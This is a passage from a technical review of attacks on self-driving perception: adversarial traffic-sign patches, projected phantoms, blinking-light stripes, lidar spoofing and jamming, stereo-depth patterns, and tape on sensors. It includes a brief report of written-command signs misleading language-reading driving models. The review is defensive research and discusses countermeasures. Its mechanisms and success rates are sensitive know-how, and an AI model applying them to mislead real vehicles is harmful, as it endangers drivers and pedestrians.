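Another precaution against perception errors made matters worse. When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared false alarms would cause unnecessary hard braking. After the delay, maximum braking could no longer prevent the collision. The system therefore sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

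Unstable classification was one cause among several. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system drove. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and the factory system avoided the collision in 17.

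Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. In Uber's own simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. But it also allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, recognised the woman correctly from 88 metres and no longer delayed emergency braking, so the result doesn't show how much the retained history contributed.

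Keeping an object's past for longer would have helped in the Tempe crash, but a hijacked track does more damage the longer the tracker keeps it, so a single value of R can't solve both problems. It might help to treat the two kinds of memory separately, keeping the positions that sensors have measured while giving less weight to a track that has coasted for several frames without a match.

### Physical tests without a tracker

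In March 2026, *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* tested attacks on small robot vehicles driving at 1 to 2 metres per second. A neural network predicted a target point on the road from each camera image, and a simple controller converted that point into a steering command. The system had no tracker between the network and the controller, so it resembled a very small end-to-end model. Each attack had ten trials, each with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight seconds under attack. The deviations below are in the controller's steering units.

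| Interference | Average steering deviation | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | none |
| One-step adversarial change to the image | 0.27 | 21% |
| Iterated adversarial change | 0.42 | 69% |
| False lane lines projected onto the road | 0.27 | none |
| Frames dropped | 0.08 | 75% |
| Frames delayed | 0.07 | 75% |

Losing three quarters of the frames changed the steering much less than feeding the network misleading frames did. Similarly, trackers bridge missing boxes far more easily than they recover from false ones. But the vehicles were slow, moving no more than 30 centimetres between images at about seven frames a second, whereas a car at 30 mph would move nearly 2 metres.

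The iterated attack altered only every third frame and still caused the largest deviation in the table. However, calculating the attack on the vehicle's own processor slowed the whole system, so the vehicle was steering by old images as well as false ones. The experiment can't separate these two effects, so it doesn't show that the errors got through because no tracker smoothed them out. The one-step attack was also far from subtle, since it could change each pixel by more than a fifth of the full brightness range.

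Only the projected lane lines entered through the camera. For the adversarial changes, the attacker already had access to the vehicle's software. The trials recorded how far the steering command departed from normal, not whether the vehicle left its lane. They did not compare these results with those from a version that had a tracker or filter.

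## What attacks achieve against cars on sale

Most of the attacks described so far targeted networks that anyone can download. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested how often such attacks also fool the secret networks in cars on sale. Most of these researchers also ran the stop-sign simulation published in 2023.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

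Traffic-sign recognition is a driver-assistance function that reads signs through a camera behind the windscreen and shows them on the dashboard. At least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the US offered it in 2023. The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They name five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), but under their agreement with the makers they cannot say which four they tested or which result belongs to which car. One car recognised stop signs, two recognised speed limits, and one recognised both, giving five pairs of car and sign.

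The researchers used the same three hiding attacks as the 2023 simulation, RP₂, SIB and FTE, all of which had already fooled networks they weren't designed for. The original code wasn't public, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks with advice from their inventors. They computed each attack once against YOLOv5 and once against Faster R-CNN. With five pairs of car and sign, this gave 30 combinations. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car didn't display the sign when the driver needed to react to it.

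The attack succeeded in every run for two of the 30 combinations and failed in every run for the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar networks.

Both successes involved the stop sign and the car that recognised both kinds of sign. One used RP₂, which had fooled unfamiliar networks only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. FTE had reached 89.8% and had also fooled one unnamed commercial car, yet it failed in all ten of its combinations here. Success on public networks is evidently a poor guide to whether a pattern will work on a particular car. The researchers reported the weakness to the maker of the affected car.

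A combination that failed three times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 63%, so the test doesn't prove any single combination harmless. But 84 failures across 28 combinations make it unlikely that many of them work often.

The researchers estimate that their results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. They divided the sales of all five candidate brands, about 4.4 million cars, by the 13.3 million cars sold that year that could have had the function. This assumes that every model of a brand has the same system as the one car tested, and it includes a brand they didn't test, so the true share could be much smaller.

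### Signs that stay in memory

A tracker typically drops an object within about three seconds of its last detection. To test whether the cars stored signs for longer, the researchers parked each one, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away, waited for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove on. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory in every run. A speed limit appeared on the dashboard as the car passed the spot where the sign had stood, and a stop sign stayed on the display until the car reached that spot.

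Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation, because the memory lasts until the car passes a particular place, however long that takes. This suits the purpose of the signs, since a new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards and a stop sign matters until the car has passed it.

Memory makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier. Suppose that an approach to a sign contains k moments at which the car could memorise it, and that an attack succeeds at each moment with probability p, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack has to succeed every time, since one detection is enough to store the sign. To make a false sign appear, it has to succeed only once:

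hiding = pᵏ

appearing = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.9 and k = 10, the hiding attack succeeds in 35% of approaches and the appearing attack in nearly 100%. Even with p = 0.1, the appearing attack would succeed in 65%. These figures are correct only if the ten moments are independent, but real errors tend to come in runs. If each attack worked at either all ten moments or none, both would succeed in 90% of approaches for p = 0.9, so the true gap between them is probably smaller than calculated here.

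### How memory changes earlier results

An attack's success also varies with distance, so the researchers divided the approach into n stretches and measured the share of frames fᵢ in which the attack succeeded in each. Their measures for a whole approach are

SysHA = Πᵢ fᵢ^(d/(n·v·t))

SysAA = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(n·v·t))

SysHA is for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. The symbol Π denotes the product of the terms for all stretches. Here d is the distance at which the network would first detect an unaltered sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the time it takes to memorise a sign. The car therefore has d/(v·t) chances to memorise the sign, divided equally among the stretches.

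The researchers applied the hiding measure to printed stop signs they filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. "Known network" means the network the attack was designed for, and "other networks" gives the average for six others.

| Attack | Known network, frames missed | Known network, SysHA | Other networks, frames missed | Other networks, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
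| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack can fail because it is weak over one range of distances. FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres, where a car that stores the signs it detects would almost certainly have stored this one.

The new measures also reverse the ranking of SIB's hiding and appearing versions. Against the known network, the hiding version succeeded in about three times as many frames as the appearing version. With memory included, the appearing version does better, at 87.6% to 45.1%. Against other networks, the figures are 64.2% for the appearing version and 12.4% for the hiding version.

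Some refinements of attacks also matter little. One design nests a small pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances. This raised the share of frames in which an RP₂ appearing attack succeeded from under 70% to over 80%. In a car that remembers what it has detected, the success rate rises only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler pattern already succeeds at least once on nearly every approach.

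These percentages depend heavily on t, the time a car needs to memorise a sign, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The test with the parked cars showed only that one second is enough. The researchers therefore averaged their results over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. For SIB at 30 mph, the formula gives about 70% if t is 1 second but 17% if it is 0.2 seconds, so the 45.1% in the table is an average of very different results.

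The formula also suggests that the slow driving on the parking roof made hiding attacks harder than they would be on a road. If memorising takes one second, a car covering 30 metres has about 13 chances to store the sign at 5 mph and about two at 30 mph. An attack with a 90% probability of blocking each chance would succeed in 25% of slow approaches and 81% of fast ones.

### What the dashboard can't show

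Memory doesn't explain which attacks succeeded and which failed on the four cars. All six stop-sign attacks failed on the one car without a memory, probably because they didn't fool its network. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from a car that does memorise stop signs, so they must have worked throughout a slow approach. Wang and colleagues say only that memory might be a major factor.

The researchers could see the dashboard but not the network's output in each frame, so they couldn't separate the effect of the network from that of the memory. They also couldn't explain why one car's stop-sign detection was more vulnerable than many public networks. They suggest that its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms or used an older network design.

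Map data are an unlikely explanation for the failed attacks, because no map would show a sign put up temporarily on a parking roof. But a sign displayed on the dashboard doesn't show how the car would respond to it, since the display and the functions that control speed might not use the same information.

The researchers tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so their prediction that appearing attacks would work better remained untested. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested an appearing attack called DiffSign on commercial systems from leading car brands. The altered signs made the cars display a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing. The attack succeeded in 97% of runs overall, with ten runs per scenario on a sunny afternoon. After each run, the DiffSign researchers moved the car away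 from the site so that a sign it had memorised would not be counted again.

This agrees with the prediction, but the gap between 97% and 6.67% doesn't measure the effect of memory, because the two studies used different patterns and signs. DiffSign's patterns may be better at fooling unfamiliar networks.

### Attacks that changed steering or speed

A wrong sign on a dashboard may only mislead the driver, but some earlier demonstrations changed how a production car drove. Those demonstrations attacked the manufacturers' own software, which the study of flashing emergency lights did not test.

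Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) also found a difference between hiding real lane lines and creating false ones. The lab tested a Tesla with Autopilot software version 2018.6.1. To stop the software from detecting a real lane line, the researchers had to surround the line with patches that they thought a driver would notice. They suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and covered lines.

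They then tested whether a network that recognises such poor lines would also detect a few marks as a line, by putting small stickers on the ground at an intersection. The software detected the stickers as a continuation of the line on the car's right. With automatic steering switched on, the car followed the false line across the intersection into the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be prepared to.

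Tencent Keen Security Lab also attacked the network that switches on the windscreen wipers, this time using the car itself to develop the pattern. The researchers had broken into the car's computer, so they could feed trial images to the network and read its score for rain. Each trial took at least a second. A barely visible alteration raised one image's score from 0.01 to 0.82 and started the wipers. Later, a pattern shown on a television outside the car also started them. Tesla objected that drivers wouldn't encounter a television directly in front of the windscreen.

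Wipers are a minor target, but the method matters because an attacker who can read a car's own scores doesn't need patterns from public networks. That access is hard to get, and Tesla closed the security hole in a later software release. Without it, an attacker could still search for patterns more slowly by watching the dashboard or wipers.

In 2020, the security company McAfee reported that a strip of black tape about two inches long on a speed limit sign could make a Tesla speed up. The researchers began with four stickers designed to fool their own sign classifier. The stickers also fooled the Mobileye camera in two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, both with the EyeQ3 chip. The researchers then removed stickers one by one until only the tape was left. It lengthened the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign, and the camera read the limit as 85. When the driver activated cruise control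 by pulling its lever twice, the car took the false limit as its target speed and accelerated. The driver braked well before the car reached 85 mph. The attack seemed to work only on the first version of this cruise-control function.

Mobileye, the maker of the camera, replied that the altered sign could also confuse a human eye and so didn't count as an adversarial attack, according to CDRinfo's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Car Into Speeding*. The tape does make the 3 look more like an 8, but McAfee says that many people who saw the sign didn't notice the alteration. Most drivers would also doubt an 85 mph limit on an ordinary street. Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) quotes the company's further argument that autonomous vehicles will also use sources such as crowd-sourced maps. A map with the correct limit could expose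 the error, but the 2016 Teslas acted on the camera's reading.

Neither Tesla nor Mobileye announced plans to fix the existing cameras. Mobileye said newer versions dealt with the problem, and a 2020 camera read the altered sign correctly in what McAfee calls very limited tests.

Sign memory could help or hinder an attack like this one, which changes a sign's meaning instead of hiding it. Wang and colleagues point out that the effect depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, the attack on a speed sign has to work in the last stretch before the sign. Otherwise, it has to work when the car first reads the sign from far away.

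### Projected people and signs

An appearing attack doesn't need a specially computed pattern. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues used ordinary pictures of people and signs, which they call phantoms. They projected an image of a pedestrian onto a closed road in front of a Tesla Model X with HW2.5 Autopilot hardware, and the car braked from 18 mph to 14 mph while under cruise control. A Tesla with the newer HW3 hardware stopped in the middle of a road when a stop sign appeared for half a second in an advertisement on a roadside screen.

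*Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article reposted by Ben-Gurion University, reports that a sign had to appear for 0.42 seconds to fool the Tesla reliably. An eighth of a second was enough to make the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device, give the driver false alerts. At 30 frames a second, these times are about 13 and four frames. Requiring several detections in a row before accepting an object, as many trackers do, would therefore not stop an attacker who can keep a picture visible for half a second.

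Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* gives Mobileye's and Tesla's first replies as the researchers reported them. Mobileye said there was "no vulnerability" because the system had seen an image of a road sign and should accept it. Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had changed the car's configuration to switch on an experimental function for recognising stop signs. The researchers answered that this change did not affect the test in which the car braked for the projected pedestrian, or another in which it followed projected lane lines towards oncoming traffic.

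Later in 2020, Tesla told the researchers that Autopilot was meant only for a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel. The researchers replied that many people don't pay full attention when they use it. Tesla's argument is also weaker for phantom braking than for false lanes. A driver who is watching the road may have time to correct a car that starts to follow a false lane, but hard braking for a phantom can begin before the driver understands what is happening, and a vehicle close behind may have no time to react.

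Tesla's argument wouldn't apply to a driverless taxi. Charlie Miller, then in charge of vehicle security at the driverless-car company Cruise, told WIRED that these attacks wouldn't have worked on most truly autonomous cars, because their lidar measures distance and a picture on a billboard is flat. The Ben-Gurion team hadn't tested such cars. Their Tesla braked even though it had radar and ultrasonic sensors. Nassi and colleagues suspect a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the car brakes for an obstacle that only the camera detects.

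They also built a program that checks whether an object is real from the camera image alone. Four small networks analyse the object's light, surroundings, surface and depth, and the program combines their outputs. Phantoms had fooled seven sign detectors between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time, and adding the program cut the rate to 0.01%. The researchers tested it on their own recordings rather than in a production car, and Nassi warned that any system which ignores objects it can't confirm will probably have some accidents.

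### Recent cars and malicious use

There is no known published test on a car identified as a 2025 or 2026 model. The newest tested cars with a known model year are the 2023 and 2024 models on the parking roof. Older results can't be assumed to hold for 2025 and 2026 models, because makers replace cameras and update software, as McAfee's result with the 2020 camera illustrates. Some newer attacks have not been demonstrated on production cars. For example, *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (Ismail, 2026) reports that signs with written commands misled language-reading driving models in simulation and on a miniature car.

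No confirmed case has come to light of someone using such an attack maliciously on a public road. Tesla said in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by anything in the Keen Lab report. In January 2020, Nassi and colleagues wrote that attacks of this kind had "not yet been encountered in the wild", and a month later McAfee described its own work as "highly academic at this time". These statements are years old, and two come from people who study attacks rather than crashes.

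The lack of confirmed cases is also weaker evidence of absence for some attacks than for others. Investigators could find stickers on a sign or on the road after a crash, but a projected image of a pedestrian leaves no physical trace. If a car brakes for no visible reason and its camera footage isn't kept, an attack would be hard to tell from an ordinary false detection.

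## Disturbances and attacks that enter through the sensors

The stickers and pictures that misled production cars were really there, and the cameras recorded them correctly. A sensor can also produce false data about the scene. In signal injection, an attacker alters a sensor's reading with light, sound or electromagnetic waves. Other attackers choose a pattern that the sensor's method of measuring can't handle, or tamper with the cover in front of the sensor. All these attacks exploit the way a sensor turns the world into numbers, so the data can be wrong before any neural network runs. Some also exploit the network's brittleness, and a more robust network would help only against those.

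### Stripes from a blinking light

Suppose a camera with a rolling shutter reads an image line by line in 16 milliseconds, and a lamp blinks 1,000 times a second. The lamp blinks 16 times during the readout, leaving about 16 bright bands with darker ones between them. At 30 frames a second, each frame starts 33⅓ blinks after the previous one, so the bands shift by a third of their spacing and the pattern drifts. If the lamp blinked 990 times a second, exactly 33 blinks would fit between the starts of two frames and the bands would stay still.

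*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents GhostStripe, a system that attacks sign recognition by lighting a traffic sign with a blinking coloured lamp. People can't see flicker above about 50 to 90 blinks a second, so the lamp looks steady to them. Guo, Wu and colleagues optimised the blinking so that the stripes it creates in the camera image make a classifier misread the sign. They also tried to keep the wrong answer the same from frame to frame, because a car that detects constantly changing answers might hand control to the driver or stop.

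The first version of GhostStripe uses a roadside device to measure the distance to the approaching car and adjusts the blinking as the sign grows in the image. This keeps the stripes in a stable position on the sign, but the attacker doesn't know when the camera starts each frame and so can't control that position or which wrong answer the stripes produce. The second version adds a sensor on the camera's power cable that detects the start of each frame. This lets the attacker choose which wrong answer the stripes produce, but installing the sensor requires access to the car, for example during a repair.

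The researchers drove a car at about 10 km/h towards a stop sign in daylight. The table gives averages over several runs, except 89.5%, which is the lowest from any run.

| Stripes | Frames misread | Frames misread as one particular sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random | almost none | almost none |
| Optimised, but not timed to the camera | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe, first version | 81.5% | about 50% |
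| GhostStripe, second version | at least 89.5% | 83.2% |

In the best runs, the first version produced the same wrong answer in 94% of frames and the second in 97%.

The camera's rolling shutter puts the stripes in the image before any network runs, but random stripes had almost no effect, so the attack also depends on the network's brittleness. The attacker needs access to the network, or at least a way to test images on it, and the researchers used a small classifier they had trained themselves. Stickers computed on public networks mostly failed on production cars, and stripes might also fail on them.

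The effect was weaker at a distance. The second version produced the chosen answer in only 46.7% of frames when the sign first came into view, compared with over 80% within 25 metres. A car that stores its first reading of a sign might therefore store the right one. When the researchers could see only the classifier's outputs, the first version never made it misclassify a yield sign, probably because of the sign's distinctive triangular shape.

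The stripes also need a short exposure. A stop sign 75 centimetres tall and 20 metres away covers about 150 lines in the camera used, which reads them in 4.5 milliseconds. With an exposure of 1 millisecond, the top and bottom of the sign collect light at different times. With 4 milliseconds, the exposures of almost any two lines overlap, and the colours run together. In a laboratory test, the attack worked well at exposures up to 1/750 of a second and never produced the chosen answer at 1/250. Longer exposures would be a poor defence, though, because they blur a moving scene.

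A camera with a global shutter exposes all its lines at once and records no stripes. Exposing the lines in random order also helps, because it scatters the pattern. Guo and colleagues note that both remedies would add to manufacturers' costs. GhostStripe can attack only one car at a time, and direct sunlight can overpower the light from its lamp. The researchers did not test whether a car would act on the misread sign.

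Earlier attacks shone a laser straight into the camera. In one that Guo and colleagues describe, the resulting stripes in the image hid up to 75% of objects from detectors and delayed braking in a simulator. Hitting the camera lens of a moving car with a laser is harder than lighting a sign. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that detects laser attacks on cameras in real time on a compact computer, with an accuracy above 90%. The rate of false alarms matters at least as much as accuracy, because at 30 frames a second, a program that is wrong about 1% of clean frames raises a false alarm about every three seconds.

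### Sound and radio waves

Some cameras have an image stabiliser, in which a motion sensor measures how the camera turns and a small motor shifts the lens to compensate. These sensors commonly contain a tiny vibrating mass that sound at the right frequency can shake. Poltergeist, an attack published in 2021, used such sound to make the stabiliser compensate for movement that had not happened, which blurred the image before it reached any neural network.

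The length of the blur in pixels is roughly

blur = focal length in pixels × false rotation speed × exposure time

with the rotation in radians per second. For a focal length of 4,000 pixels and a false rotation of 10 degrees per second, the blur is about 7 pixels at an exposure of 10 milliseconds and less than one pixel at 1 millisecond. By this estimate, the attack would do the most harm in poor light, when exposures are long.

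The attack requires a camera with a stabiliser, and the attacker must know which frequency the motion sensor responds to and get enough sound to it. As Guo and colleagues point out, Poltergeist disturbed detection in individual frames and was not designed to keep the error stable across frames, so a tracker might bridge some of the gaps in detection. Shielding the motion sensor from sound, or using a camera without a stabiliser, would remove the weakness.

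Electromagnetic waves can enter a sensor through its wiring, because any wire acts to some extent as an antenna. In an image sensor, each pixel's brightness is briefly a small voltage before a circuit converts it into a number, and interference at that moment changes the number. If the sensor reads its lines one after another, a short burst affects only some of them.

Lidar has similar weak points. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) found three: the circuit that receives the laser light, the sensors that monitor the device's condition, and the parts that steer the beam. Interference got into them even though manufacturers test these devices strictly for electromagnetic compatibility. One reason may be that such tests check for ordinary interference, while an attacker can search for the most damaging frequency. Radio waves weaken with distance, so the attacker has to come close or transmit at high power,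 but doesn't need to hit a small opening.

Radar measures distance with radio waves, so a false radio signal can enter the sensor the same way as a real echo. The radar sends out a signal whose frequency rises steadily and, as Khan and colleagues explain, multiplies this signal by the echo to find the difference in frequency. If the frequency rises by 30 megahertz per microsecond, an echo from 50 metres away arrives a third of a microsecond late and is 10 megahertz behind. A false signal 11 megahertz behind would look like an object at 55 metres, an error that involves no neural network. To cause this error, the attacker has to imitate the rising signal closely.

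### False and missing lidar points

A lidar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return:

distance = speed of light × time / 2

A lidar calculates distance from the time its laser pulse takes to return, which is 200 nanoseconds for an object 30 metres away. An attacker with an infrared laser can send a stronger pulse at another moment, and the lidar calculates a distance from that pulse instead.

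The simplest attack that makes a false object appear records the lidar's pulse and sends it back. The reply can't leave before the pulse arrives, so the false object always seems farther away than the attacker. To place an object closer, the attacker has to fire early, which means predicting when and where the lidar will send its next pulse. Older lidars make this possible because they scan in a fixed sequence. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes an attack that injected thousands of points in the shape and position of a chosen object.

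Newer lidars randomly vary the timing of their pulses. If each pulse shifts by up to 200 nanoseconds, an attacker who tries to fake the back of a car produces false points scattered over a depth of 30 metres. Random timing also defeats attacks that hide a real object by moving its points to a chosen false distance.

However, an attacker who only wants to hide something doesn't need to know the timing. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, fired pulses much faster than the lidar did, so that nearly every measurement picked up a false one. The points then land at random distances, and the shape of the real object disappears. In the study, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2024, the attack hid five real cars from a newer lidar. The lidar was stationary, and the range was at most 10 metres.

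The attack worked poorly against lidars with pulse coding. These probably send two pulses a particular interval apart and accept only echoes with the same interval, though manufacturers keep the details secret. False pulses can still match the interval by accident, and this happens more often when the attacker fires faster. But firing faster overheats the attacker's laser and weakens its pulses.

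In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) fired the attack laser more than 25 times as fast by resting it while the lidar was scanning in another direction. This requires rough knowledge of the lidar's scan timing. On three commercial lidars, the attack removed over 96% of the points in a field 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

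Better codes would help, but they need more pulses per measurement, which raises the laser power and can harm people's eyes. If the manufacturer instead spreads the permitted power over more pulses, the lidar has a shorter range.

The same study was the first to attack a lidar at ordinary driving speed. In earlier tests, the target moved at 5 km/h at most, or the attacker drove alongside it. The new system located the lidar by detecting the infrared light the lidar emits, and aimed automatically from 110 metres away at a car travelling at 60 km/h.

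| Attack at 60 km/h | Result |
|---|---|
| Hiding, rapid pulses | at least 96% success until the car was 20 metres away |
| Hiding, faster pulses for lidars with coding | 100% success until the car was 40 metres away |
| Appearing, for lidars with predictable timing | at least 1,000 false points |

A car at this speed takes 5.4 seconds to get from 110 metres to 20, which is 54 scans at ten scans a second. A tracker that requires four detections in a row would therefore have little chance of creating a track. The researchers chose 20 metres as the braking distance, which assumes hard braking at about 7 metres per second squared and no delay. Stopping from 40 metres takes half that deceleration. The attack on lidars with pulse coding therefore worked perfectly only until the car reached a point from which it could still stop, if it then detected the object at once.

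The researchers also attacked a moving car driven by Autoware.ai, an older version of Autoware. The car failed to detect an SUV-sized dummy and crashed into it. Few attacks on perception have achieved such a system-level effect on a real vehicle. However, the study assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height, which favoured the attacker.

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still considers such attacks hard to sustain on moving vehicles, because they require precise aiming and continuous contact with the sensor. The automatic aiming overcomes this difficulty, at least on a straight road. The paper also observes that jamming is easy to notice, since the density of points changes abruptly. This suggests a defence, because a car that detects the jamming can slow down even if it can't detect what the noise conceals.

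According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), a jammed point cloud is nearly random noise, and existing countermeasures can't prevent failures such as missing a pedestrian. A more robust detector would not solve the problem, because the object's shape is no longer in the data it receives. The paper proposes using the full waveform, the record of all the light that arrives after each pulse. A lidar normally reduces this record to one or a few distances and discards the rest. The true echo may still be in the full record, so the paper uses a neural network to try to recover the scene from it.

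Lidar attacks can also target the vehicle's estimate of its own position. Many vehicles work out how they have moved by aligning each scan with earlier ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) changed the injected points from scan to scan so that the best alignment was a wrong one. This succeeded more often than earlier attacks in cities and indoors, where there are many real features to align. The paper's defence compares the movement estimated from lidar with readings from the vehicle's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and don't depend on laser light. It flags a possible attack if the lidar estimate shows a movement that the inertial sensors didn't detect.

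*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) proposes an attack on lidar that needs only a well-placed mirror, not a laser. The mirror deflects the lidar's beam, so the mirror and anything behind it may return no echo. If the deflected beam hits another object and comes back the same way, the lidar places that object behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. Pulse coding and random timing should not help against this attack, because the echo is the lidar's own pulse.

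### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

A stereo camera measures depth with two lenses side by side. Software looks for the same point in both images and measures its disparity, the number of pixels by which its position differs between them. The depth is

depth = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the lenses and d the disparity. With f = 1,000 and B = 12 centimetres, an object with a disparity of 10 pixels is 12 metres away.

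To find d, the software slides a small piece of one image along the other and looks for the lowest matching cost C, a measure of how much the two differ. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes what happens if the piece shows a pattern that repeats every s pixels:

C(d) ≈ C(d + n·s) for every whole number n

The stripes line up just as well after a shift of one stripe too many or too few, so the software finds several equally good matches.

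The way a camera divides the image into pixels can even make a wrong match look better than the right one. Suppose the true disparity is 10.5 pixels, which corresponds to a depth of 11.4 metres, and the stripes repeat every 5.5 pixels. The stripes then also line up at disparities of 5 and 16. If the software tries only whole numbers first, as many programs do, it finds a perfect match at 5 and 16, while 10 and 11 are both half a pixel off. It therefore places the object at 24 or 7.5 metres.

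The numbers in this paragraph are invented. In *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues traced the weakness to the same source, the sampling of pixels and the calibration of the two cameras. Simple repeating patterns let an attacker finely control how far away real obstacles appeared. On one commercial camera, the ZED2, obstacles appeared up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. The patterns affected two traditional matching programs, which contain no neural network, and three networks trained to estimate depth.

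*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes an attack that uses a visual pattern to make part of a vehicle seem closer than it is. In a test on a real vehicle, projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle for half a second triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system. The attack also worked in a simulator at up to 40 km/h. The attacker needs only a projector or a printed pattern and some knowledge of the camera's geometry, since the effect depends on how wide the stripes appear in the camera's image.

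Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. Such accidental errors may matter more in practice than deliberate attacks, because many roads have fences beside them. Confirmed security incidents involving vehicles remain largely limited to theft and engine tuning, according to a keynote summary in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026).

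Repetition doesn't always produce an error. In *DepthVanish*, a patch that simply repeated a pattern left a depth network's estimate at 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. The attack worked only after the researchers optimised the gaps between the patterns. The two results are compatible because repetition creates several candidates but doesn't determine which one the software selects. Details such as the stripe width in pixels, the edges of the patch and the surrounding scene can favour the right one.

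Training on attack examples has so far been only a partial remedy. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) retrained networks on images with known attack patterns. This made them much more resistant to those patterns, but a new search found others that still caused errors. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also found existing defences ineffective. Their own defence uses the similarity scores from the matching step to detect and suppress false depths. Because of the geometry, several nearly equal scores are a warning sign, whatever the pattern looks like.

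Bright lights can also cause a false match. *DoubleStar* (2021) aimed a separate bright light at each of the two lenses, so that in each image one light was much brighter than the other. The software matched the two bright spots as if they were a single object and reported an obstacle close to the camera. Unlike a printed pattern, this attack requires the light to reach both lenses.

### Tape and scratches on the sensor's cover

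An attacker with physical access to the car doesn't have to aim at it while it is moving. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes a study that researchers from Munich presented in August 2026 under the name "Perspective-Shift Attacks". The attacker sticks a particular kind of tape over the lidar or the camera, both of which are accessible from outside. Laskov doubts that drivers often check these sensors. His summary gives no success rates.

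If a film bent all the light by just one degree, an object 50 metres ahead would appear almost 90 centimetres to one side of its true position. A pedestrian at the kerb could appear to be in the lane, or vice versa. The detector might recognise the pedestrian correctly and still report the wrong position, because the light is bent before it reaches the sensor.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that a scratched cover over a lens can also shift the distances that software estimates from the image. Scratching the cover of only one camera in a stereo pair created a false surface that appeared much closer than anything in the scene. Stones and careless cleaning also scratch covers, so an inspector who found such a scratch after a crash might not be able to tell whether it was deliberate.

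The attacker needs access to the car only once, after which the interference travels with it. The interference also appears in every frame, so a tracker that waits for several consistent detections gives no protection. But software could detect a scratch or the edge of a piece of tape by looking for features that stay at the same pixels while the car moves and the scene passes across the image. A clear film that bends all the light evenly would leave no such mark. Detecting it would require checking the sensor's calibration against that of another sensor or against landmarks at known positions.

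## Faults and attacks in processors, software and vehicle networks

Data that are correct when they leave the sensors can still be corrupted or delayed inside the vehicle. A processor may change a number by accident, or an attacker may cause it to do so. A busy computer or an attacker on the vehicle's network can also make correct data arrive too late.

### What one flipped bit does

A soft error is a temporary bit error in a chip that does no lasting damage. Typically, a high-energy particle strikes the chip and turns a single 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The harm depends on which bit it hits. Many networks store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent E and ten for the fraction M:

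value = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M/1024)

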